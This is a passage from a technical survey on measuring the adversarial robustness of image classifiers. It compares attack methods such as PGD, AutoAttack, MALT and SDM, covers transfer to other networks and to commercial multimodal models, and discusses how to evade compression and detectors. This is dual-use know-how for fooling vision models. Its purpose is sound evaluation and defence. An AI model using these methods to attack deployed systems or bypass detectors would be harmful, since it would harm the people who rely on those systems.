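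No single number of steps is always enough. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and steps of one pixel level, gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, according to the same paper. Black-box attacks often need more than 100,000 queries, and in one case a gradient attack took a million iterations.

A flat curve can also mean that the attack is stuck. PGD climbs towards a higher loss, and if it reaches a small peak where the image is still correctly classified, another thousand steps may leave it there. A new random start may lead elsewhere. If one start has a probability q of leading to an error, r independent starts succeed with probability

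1 − (1 − q)ʳ

For an image with q = 0.001, 10 starts find an error about 1% of the time, 1,000 starts about 63% of the time, and 10,000 starts almost always. The doubling test should therefore cover the number of starts and several step sizes as well as the number of iterations.

### Defences that slow an attack without stopping it

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced ALP, a defence that trains a network to produce similar logits for an image and its attacked version. The paper claimed state-of-the-art accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks. For targeted attacks on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 16/255, it claimed 27.9% accuracy, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

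Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the models that the developers of ALP had released. The developers' test code ran PGD for 20 steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the images were classified as the target class. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

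They also plotted the loss at each step. The attack generally needed more steps on the ALP network than on an undefended one, but accuracy fell to roughly zero on both. ALP had made the loss surface around the images bumpier, which delayed misclassification but didn't prevent it. ALP's developers replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released models aren't robust and casts doubt on the original figure, but it didn't test the models that produced that figure.

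Mosbach and colleagues found a similar pattern with two methods that are related to ALP but need less computation. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different training images similar, and logit squeezing keeps the logits small. On MNIST, with a budget of 76.5 levels out of 255, they compared the default PGD attack (40 steps of 2.55 levels) with 200 steps of 50 levels. They then repeated the stronger version from 10,000 random starts. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 test images.

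| Defence | 40 small steps | 200 large steps | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The default settings allowed each pixel to move by a total of 102 levels, which was more than the budget, so the attack did not fail because pixels couldn't move far enough. The loss surface had many local maxima, and for some images only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Adversarial training resisted the attacks much better, but its measured accuracy still fell by seven points. The strongest attack reversed the order of the last two rows, although a two-point gap on 1,000 images could be partly due to chance.

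A network trained with ALP on MNIST kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as with adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a released ALP model fell from 31.8% under 10 steps to 10.0% under 400, and to 3.6% with 100 starts. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains on the small datasets were real or only reflected a loss surface that was still too hard for their attack.

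The defence in *JumpReLU* leaves the same doubt. It replaces the network's ReLU units, which output any positive signal unchanged, with units that output zero until the signal exceeds a threshold κ:

J(z) = z if z > κ, and 0 otherwise

If the threshold κ is 0.5, a signal of 0.49 becomes 0 and a signal of 0.51 stays at 0.51. Backpropagation computes a slope of zero below κ and one above it, so the gradient does not reflect the jump at κ. An attack may therefore make slow progress even when a small change would push a signal across the threshold.

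The paper assumed that the attacker has limited computing resources, so it tested the defence with only 7 PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST. Accuracy after seven steps doesn't show whether a network resists an attack or only delays it. The DeepFool results are better evidence, because that attack has to make the network err before the experimenter measures the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool needed about three to seven times as much noise to fool the modified networks almost every time. But DeepFool also follows the gradient, so part of this increase may come from gradients that point in poor directions.

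*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* argues against such limits in general, because few realistic attackers could compute 100 iterations but not 1,000.

### Why AutoAttack is expensive

AutoAttack, which comes from the same paper as APGD, reduces the risk of relying on one badly chosen attack. It runs four attacks in sequence with fixed settings, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, uses it as its standard test.

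Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes for an image that survives all four attacks. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, ran each attack separately on a defended CIFAR-10 network. The table combines their results.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Robust accuracy when run alone |
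|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 70.36% |
| APGD towards nine target classes | 900 | 900 | 67.78% |
| FAB towards nine target classes | 1,827 | 900 | 68.26% |
| Square | 5,000 | 0 | 74.05% |
| All four | 7,827 | 1,900 | 67.73% |

FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the class boundary, and Square is a black-box attack that tries random changes. Square uses more than half of all the passes and is the weakest of the four on this network. Its purpose is to detect networks whose gradients are unreliable for the other three attacks.

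Targeted APGD alone came within 0.05 percentage points of the full set of attacks, or 5 of the 10,000 test images. The other attacks add little on a network with useful gradients, but an evaluator can't know in advance whether a new defence leaves the gradients useful.

Nearly all the computation goes to images that never flip. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network that Pan and colleagues tested, 73.71% of the images never flipped. If each of those had used the full 7,827 forward passes and the other images had used none, the average would have been 5,769 passes per image. The measured average was 5,810. On a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of 31.13%, the same calculation gives 2,437, and the measured average was 2,456.

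An attack that flips the vulnerable images in half as many steps would therefore save almost no time here. The running time depends mostly on how many passes the evaluator spends on an image before accepting that the attack has failed. Better defences also make the test longer. Pan and colleagues report that it takes 114.6 and 177.0 hours on a single NVIDIA V100 processor for the two networks at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking.

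### MALT: choosing better target classes

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but ImageNet has 999 wrong classes, and the easiest one to reach may not be among the nine.

MALT instead ranks the classes by the distance to their boundaries, which it estimates as DeepFool does. For the correct class y and a wrong class j, the estimate is

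dⱼ = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖

Suppose "wren" trails "robin" by 2.0 logits and the gradient difference has length 4, while "finch" trails by 3.0 with a gradient difference of length 10. Dividing each gap by the length gives distances of 0.5 for "wren" and 0.3 for "finch", so MALT attacks "finch" first although its logit is lower than that of "wren". MALT makes this calculation only once, to choose the targets, while DeepFool repeats it at every step.

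Melamed and colleagues prove that the rule finds the nearest class for a linear classifier and L2 distances. But their tests used L∞ budgets, for which finding a linear classifier's nearest class would require the L1 norm of the gradient difference. The rule also assumes that the gradients change little between the original image and the boundary. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions, and their measurements on two large networks broadly support it.

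The attack computes distances for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs APGD towards the nearest nine. An image that survives takes 1,900 passes (900 forward and 1,000 backward), compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. The measured speed-up was 4.9 to 5.2 times on five ImageNet networks, which supports the claim of a fivefold speed-up, but only 3.4 to 3.9 times on four CIFAR-100 networks.

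MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack flipped, and on up to seven more per network. One ImageNet network separates the sources of this result:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD towards the nine highest logits | 59.94% |
| AutoAttack | 59.90% |
| MALT | 59.84% |

On 5,000 test images, AutoAttack found two more errors than targeted APGD alone, and MALT found three more than AutoAttack. MALT saves time by leaving out AutoAttack's other three attacks, and its better choice of target classes makes up for the few errors those attacks would have found. In one example from Melamed and colleagues, the target class that worked had only the 52nd-highest logit.

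### Constraint relaxation

Pan and colleagues let their attack exceed the budget for a while. Their attack, CR, works in intervals of 30 iterations. With a budget of 8/255, the first interval goes as follows:

1. For 10 iterations the perturbation may reach 12/255, and the step size is 4/255.
2. For the next 10 the limit is 8/255.
3. For a single iteration the limit falls to 4/255, which pulls the image back towards the original.
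4. For the last 9 the limit is 8/255 again.

Each new interval halves the step size and the amount by which the limit changes, so the second interval starts with a limit of 10/255. After every iteration, the attack clips a copy of the image to 8/255 and stops if this copy fools the network, so the final image always stays within the budget. Exceeding the budget during the search is meant to help the attack escape local maxima.

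Pan and colleagues tested 105 networks from RobustBench. CR found more errors than AutoAttack on 95 of them, using on average 38.3 times fewer forward passes and 15.9 times fewer backward passes. The gain in strength is small. On the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy fell from 73.71% to 73.59%, a difference of 12 images. CR was slightly weaker than AutoAttack on two of the five ImageNet networks with published results.

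The relaxation probably explains little of the saving. Without it, the same attack gave 73.71% on that network, exactly AutoAttack's figure. CR also saves passes because it stops at the first error, tries only a few target classes and has no black-box stage.

It also stops early on many images. On the network in AutoAttack's table above, 67.55% of the images survived CR. If each had received all 150 scheduled iterations towards even one target, the average would have been at least 101 backward passes, but the reported average is 62. Pan and colleagues mention a rule that could account for this: after the first attempt, the program continues only with images that came close to a flip. Such a rule saves a lot of computation, since almost all of it goes to images that never flip, but it may drop an image just before the attack would have succeeded.

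Pan and colleagues also report that CR needs 3.4 times fewer forward passes than APGD with cross-entropy, the part of AutoAttack that takes the least computation. Their APGD run averaged 378 forward and 378 backward passes, which is too many for a single run of 100 iterations, so it must have included restarts. A single run would take about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, compared with 104 forward and 62 backward for CR. CR still found more errors, leaving 67.55% of the images correctly classified, compared with 70.36% for APGD.

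Neither MALT nor CR is a safe replacement for AutoAttack on an unfamiliar defence. The test networks all came from a ranking that already uses AutoAttack, so a defence that only Square could break is unlikely to be near the top of it. Both methods depend on gradients and might fail entirely against such a defence. The same caution applies to replacing AutoAttack's targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool.

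### When more steps cannot help

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which means that it minimises the probability of the correct class. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, point out that this is not the same as causing an error. They give two attacked versions of one CIFAR-10 image:

| Version | Probability of the correct class | Highest probability of a wrong class | Loss | Result |
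|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Still correct |
| B | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Misclassified |

Version A has the higher loss but doesn't fool the network, because the probability taken from the correct class is spread over several wrong ones. Liu and colleagues call such images "high-loss non-adversarial examples".

Bounds on the loss show when this can happen. If the correct class has a probability above one half, no other class can have a higher one, so an image with a loss below ln 2, or 0.69, is always correctly classified. With ten classes, if the correct class has a probability below one tenth, some other class must have a higher one, so a loss above ln 10, or 2.30, always means an error. Between 0.69 and 2.30, the loss alone doesn't determine the label. Both versions lie in this range, and attacks on networks trained on attacked images may rarely move the loss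 out of it.

Liu and colleagues propose an attack, SDM, that aims to maximise the difference between the highest wrong probability and the correct one. It runs in cycles of five stages. The first stage lowers the correct class's probability, the second lowers the second-highest probability, the third lowers the third-highest, and so on, so that the leading wrong class gains what the others lose. A run of 500 steps has four cycles, with 25 steps per stage.

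PGD, SDM and a version of C&W each ran for 500 steps with the same L∞ limit. APGD ran for 50 steps from each of 10 starts. The table gives success rates on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with each of four kinds of adversarial training. VAT is the standard kind.

| Attack | VAT | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| C&W | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
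| APGD | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
| SDM | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

These rates seem to include images that the network misclassified without any attack, because the paper's ImageNet results list a rate of up to 48.76% for "none". Subtracting a rate from 100% therefore gives robust accuracy.

On the MART network, C&W found errors on 5 percentage points more of the images than PGD did, and SDM added less than one point to that. C&W's older loss, based on the difference between logits, therefore already provided most of SDM's advantage over PGD there. Under an L2 budget, however, C&W found errors on only 48.60% of the images on the same network, compared with 60.42% for PGD and 68.02% for SDM, so a loss that compares classes isn't enough by itself.

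SDM needs few steps to overtake PGD. On the MART network, SDM reached 52.78% with 10 steps, 54.21% with 20, 54.36% with 50 and 54.43% with 500, while PGD reached 48.47% with 500. SDM with 10 steps also beat PGD with 500 on the other seven combinations of network and data for which Liu and colleagues report both. They chose SDM's arrangement of cycles and stages on these same networks, which favours SDM somewhat, but probably by less than its four-point lead on MART.

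PGD could pass the doubling test here and still miss these errors. If its success rate has levelled off by 500 steps, the attack has converged on high-loss images, some of which the classifier still gets right. The evaluator then needs to change the loss rather than add steps.

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 on the VAT network. SDM performed best throughout. APGD did poorly with 20 steps or fewer but improved the most as the number grew. By 500 steps it had overtaken PGD and was second only to SDM, and it levelled off only after that. A ranking by early speed would have put APGD last among these attacks.

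APGD's early progress was slow partly because the experiment split totals of up to 100 steps among five starts. With a total of 10 steps, each start got only two, which is too few for APGD's rule for halving the step size to take effect. A single start with 10 steps would be a fairer test of its early speed.

Other attacks beat SDM in some settings. On the VAT network for CIFAR-10, APGD had a higher success rate than SDM at 16/255 (92.93% to 92.63%) and at the two larger L∞ budgets, which contradicts the paper's claim that SDM had the highest success rate at every perturbation budget. AutoAttack found more errors than SDM on three of the four networks in the table above.

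SDM's advantage over AutoAttack is that it needs less computation, 15% to 20% as much in the CIFAR tests by Liu and colleagues. On one ImageNet network, a shorter, 100-step version of SDM took 3.12 hours and had a success rate of 70.31%, while AutoAttack took 111.92 hours and had a success rate of 70.52%. Replacing APGD with SDM inside AutoAttack gave the highest success rate on all eight CIFAR networks they tested, so SDM also works well alongside other attacks.

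### Attackers with a deadline

Some attackers have to stop early. An attacker altering a live video or audio stream must finish before the next piece of data arrives. *ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) divides the attacker's time into an offline part, before the input is known, and an online part, after it arrives. Ordinary PGD does all its work online. A universal perturbation, which the attacker computes once and adds to any image, needs no online work but succeeds less often.

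ROOM combines an offline stage with an online one. Offline, the attacker runs targeted attacks on a set of images and selects the perturbation with the highest total correlation with the others. Online, PGD or C&W starts from this perturbation instead of a random one and adapts it to the new image.

Guesmi and colleagues report that the warm start let PGD reach the same success rate up to 12 times faster, and C&W up to 5 times faster. They also claim attacks up to 90 times faster than existing methods, but the smaller speedups are more informative because they compare the same attack with and without the warm start. The attack fooled the MNIST classifier every time at 1,250 images per second. It succeeded on more than 60% of CIFAR-10 images at 200 per second and on 60% of ImageNet images at 16 per second. If the program handles one image at a time, these rates correspond to 0.8, 5 and 62.5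 milliseconds per image.

The attacker needs the network's weights and must be able to guess the class of the coming image, since the stored perturbation is made for a particular pair of original and target classes. If both conditions hold, a defence that only slows PGD offers less protection than PGD's step count suggests, because the attacker can do much of the work beforehand. An evaluator who wants to credit a defence for slowness should therefore set a time limit in seconds and allow any amount of preparation.

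### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training solves two problems at once. It looks for network weights θ that minimise the average loss on the worst perturbation of each training image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

The attack approximates the inner maximum at every training step. Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per image. K steps of PGD add K of each, so the compute grows by a factor of about K + 1. Training takes roughly 8 times as much compute with 7 steps, 11 times with 10 steps and 41 times with 40 steps.

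Mosbach and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 100 rounds with a 10-step attack. Attacking all 50,000 training images in every round takes a total of 50 million forward and 50 million backward passes, compared with 5 million of each to update the weights. Doubling the steps would add another 50 million of each, because training repeats the attack every round. Doubling them is more practical in an evaluation, where the longer attack can be run once as a check.

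Pan and colleagues mention that some methods reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by reusing gradients between the attack and the weight update, and others by training with a single attack step. However, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that training against FGSM, a single-step attack, can teach a network to produce misleading gradients near the training images, which lets it resist FGSM without being robust.

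An attack used for training should come close to the worst perturbation within a few steps, and its strength after 500 steps hardly matters. SDM's results at 10 steps make it a candidate, but Liu and colleagues used PGD to train their networks and SDM only to test them.

A robustness evaluation should include attacks other than the one used in training. Mosbach and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network was 95.2% accurate under the 40-step attack that had produced its training images, but 88.0% accurate under their strongest attack.

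### A procedure for the evaluation

A fast attack can show that a network is weak but never that it is robust. This suggests spending little computation at first and saving most of it for the images on which the fast attack fails.

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the norm, the budget and the test images, and measure accuracy without an attack.
2. **Screen the network.** Run a fast attack on about 1,000 random images, for example SDM with 20 steps or APGD towards a few targets chosen by MALT's rule. If accuracy falls to almost zero, no further attack is necessary. If it stays high, the result is only provisional.
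3. **Test for convergence.** On the surviving images, double the number of steps, try larger and smaller steps, and use at least 10 random starts. Continue until none of these changes raises the success rate.
4. **Vary the attacks.** Include one with cross-entropy, one with a loss that compares classes, a targeted attack and a gradient-free one. I-FGSM and PGD are too similar to count as two.
5. **Combine the results for each image.** Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack.
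6. **Look for signs of a faulty attack.** A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and an unlimited one should raise it to 100%. A gradient-free attack should rarely find an error that the gradient attacks missed.

The fifth step can change the result noticeably even when no single attack is much stronger than the others. On the VAT network, PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images and C&W on 56.28%, but each flipped some images that the other did not. Together they flipped 58.12%, more than APGD and close to SDM's 58.79%. Combining them would lower the reported robust accuracy from 43.45% for PGD alone to 41.88%.

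If the gradient-free attack finds many extra errors, the network's gradients are probably misleading, and more PGD steps are unlikely to help. The evaluator should find out which part of the defence disturbs the gradient and adapt the attack to it. One option is to build the images on a similar network without the defence and test whether they also fool the defended network. Another is to keep the defence's exact computation in the forward pass but replace the disturbing part with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

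If a defence follows a familiar design, AutoAttack can serve as the varied set of attacks, with SDM or MALT added. A new type of defence requires attacks designed for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that tests without such attacks are of very limited use, even if the standard attacks have converged.

The final report should give the robust accuracy under the combined attacks and each attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of starts. It should also plot attack success against steps, so that readers can see whether success was still rising when the evaluator stopped.

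## What an early misclassification does not show

A first-flip record describes how one network labels one attacked image before any further processing. It doesn't show whether a second network would make the same mistake, whether the wrong label would remain after ordinary image processing, or whether a detector would flag the attack.

### Transfer to other networks

An attack that takes more steps can become less effective against networks other than the one used to build it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) found this in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, which introduced MI-FGSM. They built attacked images on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on three other networks. Each run divided the same budget among its steps, so a ten-step run used steps a tenth as long as FGSM's.

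As the number of steps rose from 1 to 10, I-FGSM's success rate on the other networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. On Inception v3 itself, the two attacks had matching success rates at each step count. In the main comparison, FGSM fooled Inception v4 on 28.2% of the images, ten-step I-FGSM on 22.8%, and ten-step MI-FGSM on 48.8%. Dong and colleagues tested 12 pairings of an attacked network with another normally trained network. I-FGSM transferred worse than FGSM in ten pairings and better in two.

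Their explanation is overfitting. Networks trained for the same task learn similar class boundaries, but one network may have a small pocket near the image where it errs and the others don't. I-FGSM follows the attacked network's gradient so closely that it can end up in such a pocket. If this is right, attacking several networks at once should help, much as more training data helps a model. It did help when they built the images on three networks together. Ten steps of I-FGSM then fooled the held-out Inception v3 on 72.1% of the images, compared with 45.7% for FGSM.

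Dong and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that the steps cancel less with momentum and so produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns more generally that an attack may transfer better just because it changes the image more. Perturbation size can't fully explain the results here, because FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget and still transfers worse than MI-FGSM. But it may explain part of the gap between MI-FGSM and I-FGSM. Repeating the experiment under an L2 limit doesn't settle this, because perturbations within the same limit can still have different L2 norms.

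More steps help an attack transfer to other models when they enlarge the perturbation. In another test, Dong and colleagues fixed the step size at one pixel level and raised the budget and the number of steps together. The iterative attacks soon fooled Inception v3 every time, but their success on ResNet-152 kept rising with the budget. An image saved as soon as it is misclassified has used little of the budget, so it probably transfers poorly.

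The success rate on the attacked network barely reflects these differences. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares I-FGSM and MI-FGSM with the paper's own attack, AI-FGM, which uses a modified Adam optimiser. On the attacked Inception v3, the success-rate curves of the three attacks overlapped at every run length from 1 to 20 iterations. The table shows success rates at a budget of 16/255, with ten iterations for every attack except FGSM.

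| Attack | Inception v3 (attacked) | Inception v4 | ResNet-101 | Inception v3 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2% | 32.1% | 32.3% | 10.3% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 18.9% | 14.4% | 6.1% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 27.5% | 20.9% | 6.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 54.3% | 44.0% | 13.9% |
| AI-FGM | 100% | 60.7% | 50.2% | 17.0% |

PGD and AI-FGM fool the attacked network almost equally often, but AI-FGM fools Inception v4 three times as often as PGD does. In this study, all three plotted attacks, including the one with momentum, transferred less well to other networks as the number of iterations increased. This doesn't necessarily contradict Dong and colleagues, who stopped at 10 iterations.

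Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) report a steeper fall in *The Power of Decaying Steps*. They attacked a ResNet-50 and tested the images on Inception v3. I-FGSM's success rate peaked at 37.1% with two iterations and dropped to 15.5% with 20. They attribute the drop to the sign function. A sign step moves pixel i by α · gᵢ/|gᵢ|, where α is the step size and gᵢ is the pixel's gradient entry. This equals an ordinary gradient step with a multiplier of α/|gᵢ|, which grows as the gradient shrinks. The attack therefore doesn't take smaller steps near a maximum of the loss, where it needs them.

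The proposed remedy, MDCS, stops each pixel's multiplier from rising. Adding it to MI-FGSM raised the success rate on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%. The evidence that smaller steps caused this gain is weak, because MDCS also used a base step two to four times as large as MI-FGSM's and may have changed the images more. The benefit also depended on the attack and the network. Adding MDCS to MEF, a stronger transfer attack, lowered the success rate on one vision transformer from 65.3% to 58.7%.

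The published formula is also doubtful because it would barely change the image. The multiplier starts at 1 and can fall only to 1/|mᵢ|, where mᵢ is the accumulated gradient. The attack scales each gradient so that the absolute values of its entries add up to one, which puts 1/|mᵢ| above 10,000 for a typical pixel, so the multiplier would stay at 1. The released code presumably scales the gradient differently.

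An attack that is well suited to testing one network's robustness can be a poor choice for fooling another network. In Tao and colleagues' comparison, AutoAttack fooled the attacked ResNet-50 on 99.5% of the images but transferred worse than every other attack, fooling Inception v3 on 13.9%.

The usual mistake in testing targeted attacks is to stop them too early. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *On Success and Simplicity* that targeted transfer had seemed so difficult mainly because researchers stopped the attacks after a few iterations, before they converged. Simple attacks did surprisingly well when run for longer, especially with a loss that only raises the target's logit. With this loss, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success on one pair of networks of 31.4% after 20 iterations, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. A comparison that stopped at 20 iterations would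 have recorded less than half of the success rate reached at 300.

Running an attack for longer isn't enough by itself to make another model predict the target class. The simple attacks in these experiments also used momentum and random changes to the image during the attack, which reduce overfitting to the model the images are made on. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), I-FGSM without such techniques made Inception v3 predict the target class for only 0.1% of images made on a ResNet-50, even after 400 iterations.

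Untargeted attacks can also benefit from longer runs. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), success rose with the number of iterations for most attacks and levelled off at around 20 to 30. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack on six commercial models that process both images and text. Average success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300, then fell to 82.5% at 400 and was 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the rise is far too large to be chance, but the small changes after 300 might be. The best run length therefore depends on the attack, and extra iterations can stop helping.

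*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, uses 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Fixed counts make papers comparable, but they can favour an attack whose success rate peaks at the chosen count. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object in *SoK* that real attackers have a time limit, not an iteration limit. When they compared attacks at equal running time, some completed more iterations and succeeded more often.

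To measure transfer, the experimenter saves the image at the first misclassification and at several later steps, and tests each saved image on networks not used in the attack. These should include different designs, such as a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Plotting transfer success against both steps and LPIPS shows whether an attack transfers better at the same LPIPS or only because it changes the image more. If the attack's step size depends on the planned number of steps, the experimenter needs to run the attack separately for each number of steps.

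### Compression, blurring and the margin after the flip

When an attack first changes the classifier's label for an image, the image is often only just misclassified. Rounding the pixel values can be enough to undo the change in label, and JPEG compression or blurring usually alters those values more than rounding does.

The robin example shows what a larger safety margin requires. The last column shows how much of the perturbation a filter has to remove before the classifier labels the image "robin" again. This assumes that the filter weakens the perturbation by the same share at every pixel and leaves the photograph unchanged.

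| Step | Margin | PSNR | Share the filter must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (first flip) | −0.36 | 36.1 dB | 15% |
| 5 | −0.95 | 34.2 dB | 32% |
| 6 | −1.54 | 32.6 dB | 44% |
| 8 | −2.72 | 30.1 dB | 58% |

Four more steps make the wrong label much harder to undo, but they double the perturbation and reduce image quality by 6 dB. For any linear classifier with a starting margin of m, pushing the margin down to −κ requires a perturbation (m + κ)/m times as large as one that just reaches the boundary. Reaching a given confidence in the wrong label therefore enlarges the perturbation by the greatest factor on images that flip easily. With κ = 1, the perturbation grows by half if the margin starts at 2.00, but triples if it starts at 0.50.

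The probability of the wrong class is a poor measure of this safety margin. With two classes, a margin of −7 gives the wrong class a probability of 99.9%, and a margin of −14 gives it 99.9999%. These probabilities are almost the same, although the second image is twice as far past the boundary in logits. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018), named for this problem, ran attacks on 2,500 ImageNet images for more than 500 iterations against each of three networks. After every iteration, it recorded the highest logit, the corresponding probability, and whether the image also fooled the other two networks.

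Once an image had fooled another network, it usually kept fooling it in later iterations. This suggests that continuing past the first misclassification can make an attack more durable. But the researchers removed images that still hadn't transferred after 500 iterations, so the result covers only those that did. Fooling another network is also a different test from surviving compression or blurring.

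Ozbulak and colleagues state in their 2020 study, citing earlier work, that images made with cross-entropy are more vulnerable to blurring than those made with logit losses. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since a logit loss can keep changing the image after the cross-entropy gradient has faded. Tao and colleagues tested images against a JPEG defence, where MI-FGSM succeeded on 50.2% and MEF on 86.2%. However, they made the images on a ResNet-50 to measure transfer, and MEF also transfers much better without compression, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of JPEG.

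In the DASH experiments, three extra stages nearly doubled perceptual distortion (LPIPS). They raised average success, mostly against cleaning and compression, by only about half a percentage point, because the attack already succeeded almost every time. An attack that stops exactly at the decision boundary should gain more from its first few extra steps.

The missing measurement is a second step count. After the first flip, the attack continues, and the experimenter compresses and blurs a copy of each new image at fixed settings, for example JPEG at quality 75. The experimenter then records the first step at which the copy is still misclassified, along with the margin and LPIPS at that step. Because compression alone can change a label, the experimenter should also compress and blur the original photograph in the same way, and exclude any image whose unattacked copy is misclassified.

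### Detection by another network

A defender may not need to classify an attacked image correctly if a detector can reject it. Ozbulak and colleagues trained the detectors on plain-gradient and sign-based images as part of a larger experiment, which covered five detector networks and all four losses from their speed comparison. They used a ResNet-50 to make 50,000 attacked ImageNet images with each loss. For each loss, they trained the detectors on 47,500 genuine images and their attacked versions, then tested them on the remaining 2,500 of each. The table gives overall accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

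| Loss | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59% | 79% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Sign of cross-entropy | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Logit | 94% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Multi-target logit | 74% | 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

Speed doesn't predict detectability, even among these four losses. Cross-entropy was the fastest loss at equal perturbation, and its images were the hardest for the smaller networks to detect. The sign-based images were among the easiest, but images made with the plain logit loss, the second fastest, were about as easy.

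A second experiment further weakens the connection between an attack's speed and how hard it is to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues trained each detector on all four kinds of attacked image together, with 200,000 genuine images for balance. AlexNet now identified 52% of the images made with the slower multi-target logit loss, about the same as the 53% for cross-entropy, and 76% of the sign-based ones. ResNet-152 identified at least 93% of every kind.

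Perturbation size may explain some of these differences. Cross-entropy flipped the label with the smallest L2 change in the speed comparison, so its images may be harder to detect because they contain less noise rather than because the noise has a less recognisable pattern. A detector test on perturbations of equal L2 size would distinguish between the two explanations.

The accuracies are also probably somewhat too high. Ozbulak and colleagues tried several training settings for each detector and reported the one that scored best on the test images, which favours settings that happened to suit those images. This can't explain the gap between 59% and 92%, but it could affect differences of a point or two.

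High accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how well a detector would work when attacks are rare. The ResNet-152 detector correctly identified about 99% of both genuine and sign-based attack images. If one image in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 images it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks but also reject 999 genuine images, so about nine out of ten alarms would be false.

The study is evidence only that, in 2020, large networks could learn to recognise four kinds of perturbation made on one ResNet-50, and that small networks recognised sign-based perturbations more easily than those from the unmodified cross-entropy gradient. It doesn't establish that the detectors would work on images made with another network or an unfamiliar attack. The attacks also weren't designed to avoid detection. A detector is a neural network, so an attacker who knows its weights can add its output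 to the loss and try to fool the classifier and the detector at once. That would probably take more steps or a larger perturbation, which the original first-flip count doesn't include.

A fuller test would train detectors on images saved at the first flip, with the perturbations matched in size, and choose the training settings using a separate set of images. It would then measure how many attacked images the detector catches when it rejects no more than a fixed share of genuine ones, such as 1%. Some of the test images should come from attacks and source networks that were not used to develop the detector, and some from an attack that targets both the detector and the classifier. For that last attack, the test should record the first step at which the classifier misclassifies the image and the detector accepts it.
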